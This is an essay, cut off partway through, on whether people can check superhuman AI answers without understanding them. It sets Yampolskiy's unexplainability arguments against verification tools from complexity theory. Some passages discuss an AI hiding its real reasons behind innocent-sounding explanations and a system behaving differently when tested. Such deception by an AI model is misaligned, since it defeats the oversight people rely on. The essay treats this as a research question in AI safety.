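# Can we check an AI's work without understanding it? Unexplainability arguments and the reply from complexity theory

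## Explaining, producing and checking an answer

Verifying an AI system's work means establishing that an answer is right or, more ambitiously, that the system will behave acceptably on any input. If people can do the same task, they can check an answer by redoing the work and comparing the results. They can't do this with a superhuman system, one that outperforms every person at its task, and researchers disagree about how much checking is still possible.

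In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that some decisions of a superintelligent system will never have an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. This seems to imply that nobody could verify those decisions either. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, offers a reply. Checking an answer can take far fewer of these resources than finding it, and complexity theorists have designed procedures that let a checker with little computing power catch a much more powerful party that lies. It is not known how widely such procedures apply, since for many important questions nobody knows an easy way to check an answer.

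### Four tasks

This dispute tends to blur the differences between producing, checking, understanding and explaining an answer. Producing an answer means coming up with it. Checking it means deciding, on good grounds, whether to accept it. Understanding it, as the word is used here, means being able to follow why it is right. Explaining it means giving an account, meant for a person to follow, of why it is right or why the producer arrived at it.

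Factoring a large number, which means splitting it into the primes that multiply to give it, can be much harder than checking the result. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a string of 130 digits followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two secret primes, one of a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA published in 1991 to test its encryption scheme. The previous record in the series, RSA-250, had taken a team several months and thousands of computers. Hall reported in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu gave almost no account of the method. Checking the answer did not require one, because anyone could divide RSA-260 by Lu's number and see that there was no remainder.

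Two weeks later, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of a still larger challenge number, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work for one graphics processor). A reader who distrusts Claude can check the factors with one multiplication. That reader then fully understands why the factors are right, but may still have no idea how anyone found them. "Explanation" can mean an account of either, which is one reason the dispute gets confusing.

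In mathematics, different parties often do the four tasks. In the autumn of 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced an eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory, and mathematicians had failed for decades to rule them out. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Bill Banks of the University of Missouri wrote a detailed 19-page account of the argument, after which Bryce Kerr shortened it to six pages and Ben Green of Oxford to five. An expert can check a proof of that length in a few hours. Banks's account is an explanation in the ordinary sense, but the correctness of the original proof did not depend on this extra work.

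Nobody has proved that factoring must stay hard. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number, the minimum size now recommended for RSA keys, would take roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260, but the estimate's assumptions include the present state of factoring algorithms. Those assumptions now look less safe. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warning*, reported that the US National Security Agency called in December 2026 for an immediate move to newer encryption after private warnings from AI companies. However, Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, noted that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA. If somebody does find a fast way to factor, producing the answer will take little computation, as checking it already does.

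### Freivalds' test

Some checks are easy to fool. The two primes of RSA-260 end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, so their product must end in 199, as RSA-260 does. Checking the last three digits catches many accidental errors. It would not catch a cheat who knew that the reader would check only those digits, because it is easy to invent two long numbers with suitable endings. A checker who looks at only part of an answer to save work does better to choose that part at random, after receiving the answer.

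In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check of this kind for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get the entry in a given row and column of the product AB, one multiplies the numbers in that row of A by the matching numbers in that column of B and adds the results. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Now suppose someone claims the product is a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), whose last entry is too large by one.

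The checker tosses a coin for each column and so gets a random list of 0s and 1s, the test vector r. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C really is the product, the two must agree, because A(Br) always equals (AB)r. With two columns there are four possible vectors:

| Test vector r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
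| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |

The vector (1, 0) selects the first column of C, which is correct, so the check misses the error. The check detects the error with the vector (0, 1), which selects the second column.

Magniez and Gallard (2013), in *INF 554*, state that for matrices of any size and any pattern of errors, the test always accepts a true product and rejects a false one with probability at least one half. The proof uses the difference D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, and C passes the test only if D times r is zero in every row. Once every coin has been tossed except the one for d's column, the other coins contribute some total s to the row containing d. That row comes to s if the last coin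 gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them can be zero, and at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error.

One test is weak evidence, but flipping new coins for each test makes the tests independent. The chance that a false product passes 20 tests is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 1000 by 1000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications (1000 × 1000 × 1000). One test needs three products of a matrix with a vector (Br, then A(Br), then Cr, as listed in the notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525*). Each product takes a million multiplications, so one test takes three million and twenty tests take 60 million. Faster methods exist for large matrices, but the number of steps in the best of them still grows as about the 2.37th power of the matrix's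 width, while the number in the test grows as the square. The risk of missing an error can also fall by more than half with each test. A version taught at Georgetown University replaces the coin tosses with the successive powers of one random number, in a suitably large finite number system, and for a 1000 by 1000 matrix it misses an error at most one time in a thousand.

The test is reliable only if whoever supplies C commits to it before the coins land. Someone who knew that (1, 0) was coming could write anything in the second column. If the coins are unpredictable and C passes 20 times, the checker has excellent grounds to believe that C is correct without recomputing any entry of the product. The checker has to understand the test, but not how C was produced.

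### Prover, verifier and certificate

Complexity theorists describe such situations with two parties. The prover is a powerful party that produces an answer and argues for it, and it may lie. The verifier is a weaker, trusted party that decides whether to accept. Their procedure should have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true claim if the prover argues for it honestly. Soundness means the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, however the prover behaves. In the definition taught at Georgetown University, soundness has to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

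That last condition makes the theory relevant to superhuman AI, because a verifier with a sound procedure does not need to estimate how clever the prover is. Freivalds' test meets the condition, since the argument about the last coin works for every false C, whether it comes from a careless student or a machine that searched for the most deceptive matrix possible.

A verifier often needs a certificate, which is extra information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, collects examples, including optimisation problems where a large computer finds both the best solution and a certificate that a phone could use to confirm that no better one exists. A certificate can also show that a problem has no solution. For the equations x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 7, the instruction "double the first and compare" is enough, because it shows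 that 2x + 2y would have to equal both 6 and 7. Cook points out that showing a problem has no solution is typically harder than showing it has one, since a failed search may have missed a solution. An interactive proof, in which the verifier asks random questions that the prover cannot predict, sometimes works when a single message from the prover is not enough.

### P, NP and coNP

Three classes of yes-or-no questions make this more exact. P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP because a completed grid can serve as the certificate. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove the "no" answer for every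 grid without a solution.

The mirror image of NP is coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this number prime?" belongs to coNP, because a factor proves that it is not. The question also belongs to NP, less obviously, because primes have certificates of their own. A Pratt certificate for 7 is the number 3, together with the fact that 7 − 1 has the prime factors 2 and 3. The verifier raises 3 to the powers 6, 3 and 2 and divides by 7 each time. The remainders are 1, 6 and 2, and a theorem of number theory guarantees that this pattern, a 1 at the full power and no 1 at the others, occurs only for primes. (In a larger certificate the prime factors need certificates too.)

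Any question in P is also in NP, since a verifier who can find the answer quickly needs no certificate. The conjecture that P differs from NP states that some questions have "yes" answers that are quick to check, but no method answers them quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, within about four hours of each other, published proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the arithmetic needed to compute polynomials. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that P versus NP itself stayed open. According to 新智元, the Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the short proof about Landau–Siegel zeros as a strong hint that P and NP differ. It is weak evidence, because the conjecture is about every possible method on ever longer inputs, and one proof that people overlooked for decades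 is mostly evidence about how well people find proofs.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP would explain why a powerful prover is useful, but checking does not depend on it. If P equaled NP, certificates would work as well as they do now, and the verifier could in principle find the answers to NP questions without a prover.

### The argument in three steps

With these terms the pessimistic case takes the following form:

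1. Some superhuman decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible.
2. What we cannot understand, we cannot check.
3. So systems that make such decisions cannot be shown to be safe.

The wording condenses Yampolskiy's position. He argues for the first step at length and presents the second as a warning that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without an explanation would "not be able to tell if it begins providing wrong or manipulative answers". He does not state the conclusion outright in that paper, but he writes that unexplainable decisions make a system much harder to evaluate and debug, and he lists unverifiability among the related impossibility results. The word "some" in the first step does not weaken the argument, because showing that a system is safe requires ruling out harm in all its decisions, and a single decision that nobody can check would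 prevent this.

The reply from complexity theory does not dispute the first step of the argument, but it denies the second, that we cannot check what we cannot understand. A person can check both Lu's factor and the matrix C without knowing where they came from, so the second step is false as a general rule. A defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker claim, that we cannot check some of what we cannot understand. This is much harder to deny, and it still supports the conclusion if the decisions on which safety depends are among the uncheckable ones. The disagreement is then about which questions have a sound check that people can carry out in practice, and the examples so far come from arithmetic, where "right" has a precise meaning.

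### Checking an answer and checking the system

The examples are about single outputs, but the conclusion is about the system that produces them. If C passes Freivalds' test, C is almost certainly the product of A and B. The program that computed it may still get the next product wrong, or copy the user's files while it works. The claim that the program always multiplies correctly covers every possible input, so no number of correct products proves it.

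The gap does no harm in some uses. Cook remarks that an unreliable generative AI is acceptable where its solutions are far easier to verify than to generate. If a verifier tests every matrix before anyone uses it, a program that often gets products wrong does little harm beyond wasting time. But a system that acts directly, say by sending messages or moving money, may do harm before anyone has run a check, so its users need some assurance about it in advance. Cook describes consulting work that provides a modest form of this assurance by estimating how often a language model fails at its task and whether that rate is tolerable. An error rate measured on a sample carries over to later cases only if they resemble the sample and the system does not behave differently when it is being tested.

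## The argument that superhuman decisions cannot be explained

Yampolskiy's argument concerns the hardest kind of system to explain, a superintelligence working in new and unrestricted domains. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is completely explainable, but claims two impossibility results for a superintelligence. Unexplainability means that nobody can explain certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

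Both definitions demand perfect accuracy, but neither specifies what the explanation has to be accurate about. Yampolskiy acknowledged this two years later in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). An "explanation" could therefore be an account of how the machine reached its answer or of why the answer is right. Most of Yampolskiy's arguments are about the first, and they are weaker when applied to the second.

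### A loan decision with 100 factors

Suppose a bank uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training, to decide who gets a loan. The network considers 100 facts about each applicant and refuses someone. A list of all the facts and weights would be an exact explanation, but it would just be a copy of the model, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. Naming the one or two facts that counted most would be more useful. Yampolskiy objects that this explanation is inexact, because the other facts also contributed and a decision based on the top one or two alone might have gone the other way.

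Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of this dilemma. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its shortest program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

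However, they may differ on an input other than the one someone wants explained. Suppose the bank's model adds up points and approves a loan at 50 or more. The applicant's missed payments count for −40 and existing debts for −30, and each of the other 98 facts can add at most one point, so the total cannot exceed 28. "Your missed payments and debts rule out a loan" is a short and completely accurate explanation of this refusal. The same explanation would not work for an applicant whose missed payments and debts came to −10, since the other 98 facts could raise the total to 88.

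Rao shows more generally that, for a given complexity, the best explanation of how a model behaves near one case is at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model. This doesn't guarantee that a good short explanation exists. In a deep network the effect of one fact depends on many others, and a statement like the one about missed payments may be very hard to find. Such a statement also shows only that the refusal follows from the bank's model, not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

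Requiring 100% accuracy also rules out shorter explanations that are mostly right, which exist even for functions with no pattern. For a yes-or-no function, a list of nine-tenths of the answers is a tenth shorter than the full table of answers, and it is wrong on at most a tenth of the inputs. For large tables, this disproves Rao's claim that for nearly all random yes-or-no functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

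### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy's second argument starts from the fact that a decision depends entirely on the system's input and its model, which one can encode together as a single integer. An explanation must be simpler than the complete model to be useful, but it must also keep all the information relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy concludes that explaining is a form of lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that a computer can restore it exactly. Some integers have no shorter description, so some decisions would have no useful explanation that is also exact.

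The mathematical part of this argument is correct, as a count shows. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 binary digits. There are only 2,047 strings of ten digits or fewer (including the empty one), and each can be the description of at most one longer string. So at most 2,047 of the million strings have a description at least ten digits shorter, which is fewer than one in 512. The same limit holds for strings of any length. A string chosen at random therefore almost certainly can't be shortened by more than a few digits.

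A trained model, however, is not a string chosen at random. Yampolskiy himself cites a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without any human knowledge of the game. In principle, anyone with the rules of Go, the training program and the random numbers used in training could reproduce the weights exactly, so the weights have a description much shorter than themselves. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, this kind of description is long because it has to include the training text. Nobody knows the length of the shortest exact description of such a model, and there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity.

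The Go program also creates the opposite problem for the argument, because something can be compressed without becoming comprehensible. The program's recipe is short, but reading it does not help anyone understand why the program played a particular move. Yampolskiy's paper itself quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author, who wrote that Kolmogorov complexity measures "the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them".

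A more careful argument says only that an explanation has to be short enough to read, not that a short one will be understood. Suzuki and Wang (2026) take this approach in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, pointing out that a model's weight file is itself a completely faithful description of the model. For a small language model with seven billion weights, stored at eight bits each, the file has 56 billion bits. Someone reading English at 238 words a minute, day and night, takes in about four billion bits a year, so reading the file would take 14 years. Yampolskiy similarly says that a network rewritten as a huge tree of "if" statements is human-readable but not human-understandable.

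Suzuki and Wang then prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. Let x be an input and y an output. Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives y when it receives x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. An explanation e is completely faithful on x if a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible output. If e has |e| characters of at most L bits each, then

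−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system, x or y. The idea behind the inequality is again compression. Someone who knows the probabilities can pick out y with a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits, which is short if the system considers y likely. The explanation and the code together amount to a program for producing y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. (The third term is the cost of marking where the explanation ends.) A system performs well if it gives high probability to the right outputs. If those outputs are also complex, the explanation has to be long.

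This result is sounder than Yampolskiy's reduction to compression, but less restrictive than it looks. A program can always produce y by containing it, so C(y|x) never exceeds the length of y by more than a constant. For a loan decision, where y is "yes" or "no", the inequality therefore requires almost nothing. And if a system always gives the same output on x, stating that output counts as a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on x, because the definition doesn't require an explanation to include a reason.

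The measure also does not reflect how hard an answer is to find. Given RSA-260, a very short program can produce its smaller factor by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number divides it. The program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, but C(y|x) depends only on its length. By this measure the factors of RSA-260 are simple, although finding them took a record-setting computation. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their theorem leaves out. This is a serious gap for the dispute about superhuman AI, since much of what such a system could do for people is find answers that they would take too long to find themselves.

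The practical advice of Suzuki and Wang is also milder than Yampolskiy's. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and they want regulators to assume that every explanation is incomplete. They also allow for a simpler substitute model where users can accept worse performance, since a simple model can have a short and faithful explanation. Yampolskiy considers a similar option, limiting a system to decisions that it can explain, but rejects it because the system would no longer make the best decisions, which might be unsafe. Such a system is still possible, though, and a bank might reasonably accept slightly worse lending decisions in return for reasons that it can check.

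### The gap between minds

Even a perfect explanation is useless to someone who can't follow it. Yampolskiy compares people faced with a superintelligence to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and is told about a seed and an egg, because the child would not understand DNA and fertilisation. He expects a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored so high, and he thinks the practical barrier may be much lower. IQ scores rank people against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 250 would belong to about one person in 10²³ and is not meaningful as a measurement. The number provides no evidence that some concepts are too hard for every human, though that claim does not depend on it.

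A more exact version of the argument comes from the theory of automata, which are idealised computing machines. A finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions, because the number of open brackets can exceed what it can track. A machine that can also add notes to a pile and read the top one can do this. Yampolskiy suggests that the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the gap between these two machines. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine might hold a trillion.

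The comparison leaves out two kinds of help. The first is writing, since a person with enough paper can match brackets to any depth. The second is a certificate from a more powerful party. A verifier may receive one, but these results concern machines that decide everything by themselves. Yampolskiy accepted the point about tools in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). He said that notes, computers and narrow AI systems help people do better, but he thought the remaining difference would still be significant.

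The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of such a barrier. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, the first step of the pessimistic argument is false, because no accurate explanation of a decision would be permanently beyond people. The cosmologist Brian Keating put this view to Yampolskiy in *Roman Yampolskiy*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Into the Impossible. As Keating described it, human knowledge can grow without limit, so every problem can be solved, including the control of a superintelligence.

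Yampolskiy answered that in theory an average person with pencil, paper and infinite time could probably work out everything, but in practice nobody could verify a proof a billion pages long. (Reading it would take about 4,000 years without a break, at 500 words a page and the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use.) He agreed that people and machines are technically in "the same class of automata", but said that this does not matter for safety, because people would have no time to react to a system a billion times faster.

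This is a good answer to someone who infers from universality that people will keep control, but it gives up part of the original claim. In 2019 Yampolskiy wrote that some decisions of superintelligent systems would never be explainable "even in principle", although he conceded in the same paper that with infinite time people might belong to the same class as the machines. The remaining claim is about time and memory. Deutsch's view doesn't refute that claim, since a person who could understand a proof after 4,000 years of reading can't use it to decide anything today. But complexity theory studies limits on time and memory, and it shows that a task often requires far too much of them in one form and little in another.

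Yampolskiy also told Keating that Deutsch ignores dozens of known impossibility results, such as the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Results like this contradict a simple claim that everything is possible, but they do little to show that machines can understand what people cannot, because the halting problem limits every computer, including a superintelligent one.

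### Decisions as conjectures

Yampolskiy describes an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. He maps decisions onto conjectures about the natural numbers, so that explaining a decision corresponds to proving a conjecture. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that has a computable list of axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove every true statement about the natural numbers. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation.

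Yampolskiy adds that he does not claim the mapping preserves the decision's meaning, and calls it a useful tool for showing impossibility. This concession defeats the argument as it stands. If any decision can correspond to any conjecture, one could map a tic-tac-toe move onto an unprovable statement. The move would then be unexplainable, even though he accepts that tic-tac-toe programs are completely explainable. The argument would establish something about a real decision only if the conjecture expressed what makes that decision right.

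Gödel's theorem does not apply to one natural choice of conjecture, "This program refused this applicant." That statement is about a computation that has finished, so a record of every step proves it. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe such a record as the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision. The record may be far too long to read, but then the obstacle is its length, as it was with the file of weights. Incompleteness is more relevant to universal claims, such as that a system never does harm. It also creates no special gap between people and machines, because if a statement has no proof from the axioms that people accept, a superintelligence can't find one from those axioms either.

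Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists unexplainability as not proven in its table of results. They note that the claim depends on treating explanations as proofs and assumes an honest system or access to the full model. They also list Yampolskiy's version of incomprehensibility as not proven, but they count as proven a related theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, who used a stricter definition of comprehension and showed that an agent can't fully comprehend itself. Yampolskiy's 2019 arguments are better read as reasons to expect that some decisions will be unexplainable than as proof that they will be.

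### Explanations that mislead

The warning about accepting an AI's answers as if they came from an oracle, a source people can question but not inspect, does not depend on Gödel or on compression. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence could also give false explanations, tailored to what it knows about a listener's mind and weaknesses.

Brcic and Yampolskiy develop this point as the "unfairness of explainability." Any explanation that people can follow is simpler than the computation behind the decision, and many simple explanations fit the same decision. Suppose the bank's system refuses an applicant because of where she lives, but she also has a short credit history. "Your credit history is too short" fits the refusal. Someone who sees only the decision and this explanation can't tell whether it is the real reason. A system that is hiding its real reason can therefore choose whichever explanation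 sounds most innocent, and it can hide more if it is better at predicting what the listener will believe.

This seems to me the strongest part of the case. It is a reason against using explanations to check an AI's work, but it does not show that checking is impossible without them.

 

Yampolskiy notes that most people can't explain how they recognise a face. But it is easy to check whether they have recognised the right person. The warning applies in full only to answers that people can't test without hearing the reasons for them.

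### Why Yampolskiy demands 100%

Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute interview, pressed Yampolskiy on the point that explanations can be useful without being perfect. Perry said that adults give children simplified explanations all the time, and good parents still act in their children's interests. Yampolskiy agreed, but replied that the child is not in control. He also argued that explanations leave out more as the gap in intelligence grows. An explanation between near equals may skip one minor factor, but a superintelligence explaining a decision to a person would leave out most of what went into it.

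Yampolskiy insists on perfection mainly because the possible harm is so large. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) writes that where the survival of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He told both Perry and Keating that a very low failure rate would not be enough for a system that makes a billion or more decisions a minute. At a billion decisions a minute, a failure rate of one in a billion means an average of one failure a minute, or 1,440 a day.

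The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the reliability of decisions, while his definitions concern the accuracy of explanations. A harmless decision stays harmless even if its explanation is slightly wrong. The arithmetic also doesn't show that we need certainty. Suppose each of the billion decisions a minute were a matrix product, and a verifier ran Freivalds' test 80 times on each, with new random choices every time. The chance that even one false product passed all 80 runs in a century would be less than one in 20 million. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves conclude that guarantees of 100% safety are unobtainable but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and they ask how strong a guarantee would be enough. For matrix products, the guarantee can be as strong as anyone wants, but most decisions that could threaten humanity have no such test.

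In his more recent statements, Yampolskiy emphasises predicting the system more than explaining its answers. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), recorded on 1 September, he said that researchers might find one unit in a network that responds to faces, but that this gives no information about the network as a whole. Guaranteeing future behaviour would require understanding how the whole network reaches its decisions. He contrasted a program that schedules flights, where a tester can look for known errors such as a departure dated after the arrival, with a system that invents new physics, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. This version of the argument depends on whether people can state what a safe result would be and then test for it, and doesn't need perfect explanations or Gödel's theorem.

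### The queen sacrifice

Yampolskiy describes an ideal explanation as a proof of correctness, which allows the reply from complexity theory. His example is a chess program that gives up its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is completely accurate because it is about the position on the board, not the program's weights or how it found the move, and a player of modest skill can follow it.

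He also grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, although he adds that both could be beyond the smartest human. Checking an algorithm's results can take even less, as with Freivalds' test. So even if people could not understand any superhuman algorithm, they might still be able to check some of the results.

In the interview with Keating, Yampolskiy argued that a chess player who sees two or three moves ahead can't tell whether a move by a grandmaster who sees 12 ahead is brilliant or stupid. That is true if the weaker player is shown only the move, but if the grandmaster also shows a forced mate that follows from it, the weaker player can check the mate one step at a time.

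How much work this takes depends on the position. If the opponent has only one legal reply at each turn, the whole proof is a single line of 23 moves, 12 by the attacker and 11 by the defender. If the opponent always has 30 replies, a complete proof must answer all of them, which takes 30¹¹ lines, or about 18 quadrillion. Nobody could read that proof, so a player who wants to be sure of the mate would need a way to test the grandmaster's claim without going through every line.

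## The reply from interactive proofs

A complete written proof of the grandmaster's mate may be too long for anyone to read. Interactive proofs, which complexity theorists developed in the 1980s, replace the written proof with questions that the prover can't predict. They are the best reason to think that a weak verifier can check a much stronger prover's claims.

### Two wallets

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) explains the idea with an example from a textbook. The verifier can't tell red from green, and her two wallets look the same to her. The prover tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks which one is red.

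If the wallets differ in colour, a prover with normal colour vision always answers correctly. If they are the same colour, nothing the prover sees depends on the coin, so any answer is right with probability one half. A lying prover passes k rounds with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than 1 in 10³⁰ after a hundred. This is the chance that a liar passes, not the chance that the wallets match. It is the same however intelligent the prover is, because intelligence doesn't help in guessing a fair coin.

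By the end, the verifier has very good reason to believe that the wallets differ, though she still can't see the difference. But she has tested only whether the prover can tell them apart. A prover who had noticed a scratch on one of two red wallets would pass every round. She can conclude that the colours differ only if she knows that the wallets are alike in every other way.

A mathematical version of the test avoids this problem. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a certificate that the two graphs are isomorphic. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, described an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, a claim nobody had previously known how to prove efficiently. Their verifier picks one of the two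 graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but has to guess if they are, because the copy could equally have come from either.

The coin tosses are essential because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, and that text would be an ordinary certificate. In their draft textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) prove that interactive proofs with a predictable verifier exist for exactly the problems in NP, however many questions the verifier asks.

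### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, a far more general tool that tests a claim about the sum of a very long list of numbers. The numbers are the values of a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

Let f(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of f, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 10. Both parties calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The verifier could check the claim by adding the four values, 0 + 3 + 1 + 6. With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values, and a computer adding a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

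The protocol deals with one variable at a time. The prover first adds up f over y and leaves x as a variable. Since f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + (3x + 3), an honest prover sends 4x + 3. The verifier checks that the values of this formula at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed 10. They do, since 3 + 7 = 10, but the prover may have invented a formula that passes this check. So the verifier picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 5, and computes 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 23.

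The prover sends f(5, y), which is 5 + 13y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 7, and gets 5 + 13 × 7 = 96. No variables are left, so the verifier computes f(5, 7) itself. The result is 5 + 70 + 21 = 96, which matches, so the verifier accepts.

The table compares this run with one in which the prover claims a total of 11.

| | True claim: 10 | False claim: 11 |
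|---|---|---|
| Prover's first formula | 4x + 3 | 5x + 3 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Its value at x = 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Prover's second formula | 5 + 13y | 5 + 18y |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 23 = 28 |
| Its value at y = 7 | 96 | 131, which leaves 30 |
| Verifier's own value of f(5, 7) | 96 | 96 |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

A prover who claims 11 can't send the honest formula 4x + 3, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. It has to send a different formula, and the verifier accepts only those of the form ax + b, since f contains no higher power of x. Two different formulas of this form agree for at most one value of x. For example, 4x + 3 and 5x + 3 agree only at x = 0. The verifier picks such a value with probability at most 1/101. If it does, the prover is safe, because the remaining claim is true and honest answers will now pass. Otherwise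 the prover has to defend another false claim. If it sent 5x + 3 and the verifier picked x = 5, it has to claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 28.

The second round works the same way. The prover's false formula for y agrees with the true one for at most one value of y, and unless the verifier picks that value, it catches the lie by computing f(5, 7). Across both rounds, the prover therefore goes undetected with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, a little under 2%.

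MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the general bound. If f has m variables, none raised to a power above d, and the parties calculate modulo a prime p, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most md/p. With 100 variables, d = 1 and a 128-bit prime, that probability is less than 1 in 10³⁶. The verifier takes part in 100 short rounds and evaluates f once.

The notes also show why the verifier needs that evaluation. In their example, f = x₁ + x₂ modulo 7. The prover answers the first round honestly, and the verifier picks x₁ = 5. The true second formula is 5 + x₂, but the prover sends 4x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 have the same sum modulo 7 as those of the true formula. The prover's messages therefore pass every check for consistency with one another. The verifier detects the lie only when it picks x₂ = 3 and computes f(5, 3) = 1, because the prover's formula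 gives 5.

### From logic to polynomials

Sums of polynomials are useful because many other claims can be restated as claims about them. If we write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", then "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The last polynomial equals 0 when x and y are both 0, and 1 in the other three cases, so its values add up to 3, the number of ways to make "x or y" true. In the same way, any logical formula has a polynomial whose values add up to the number of true/false assignments that satisfy the formula.

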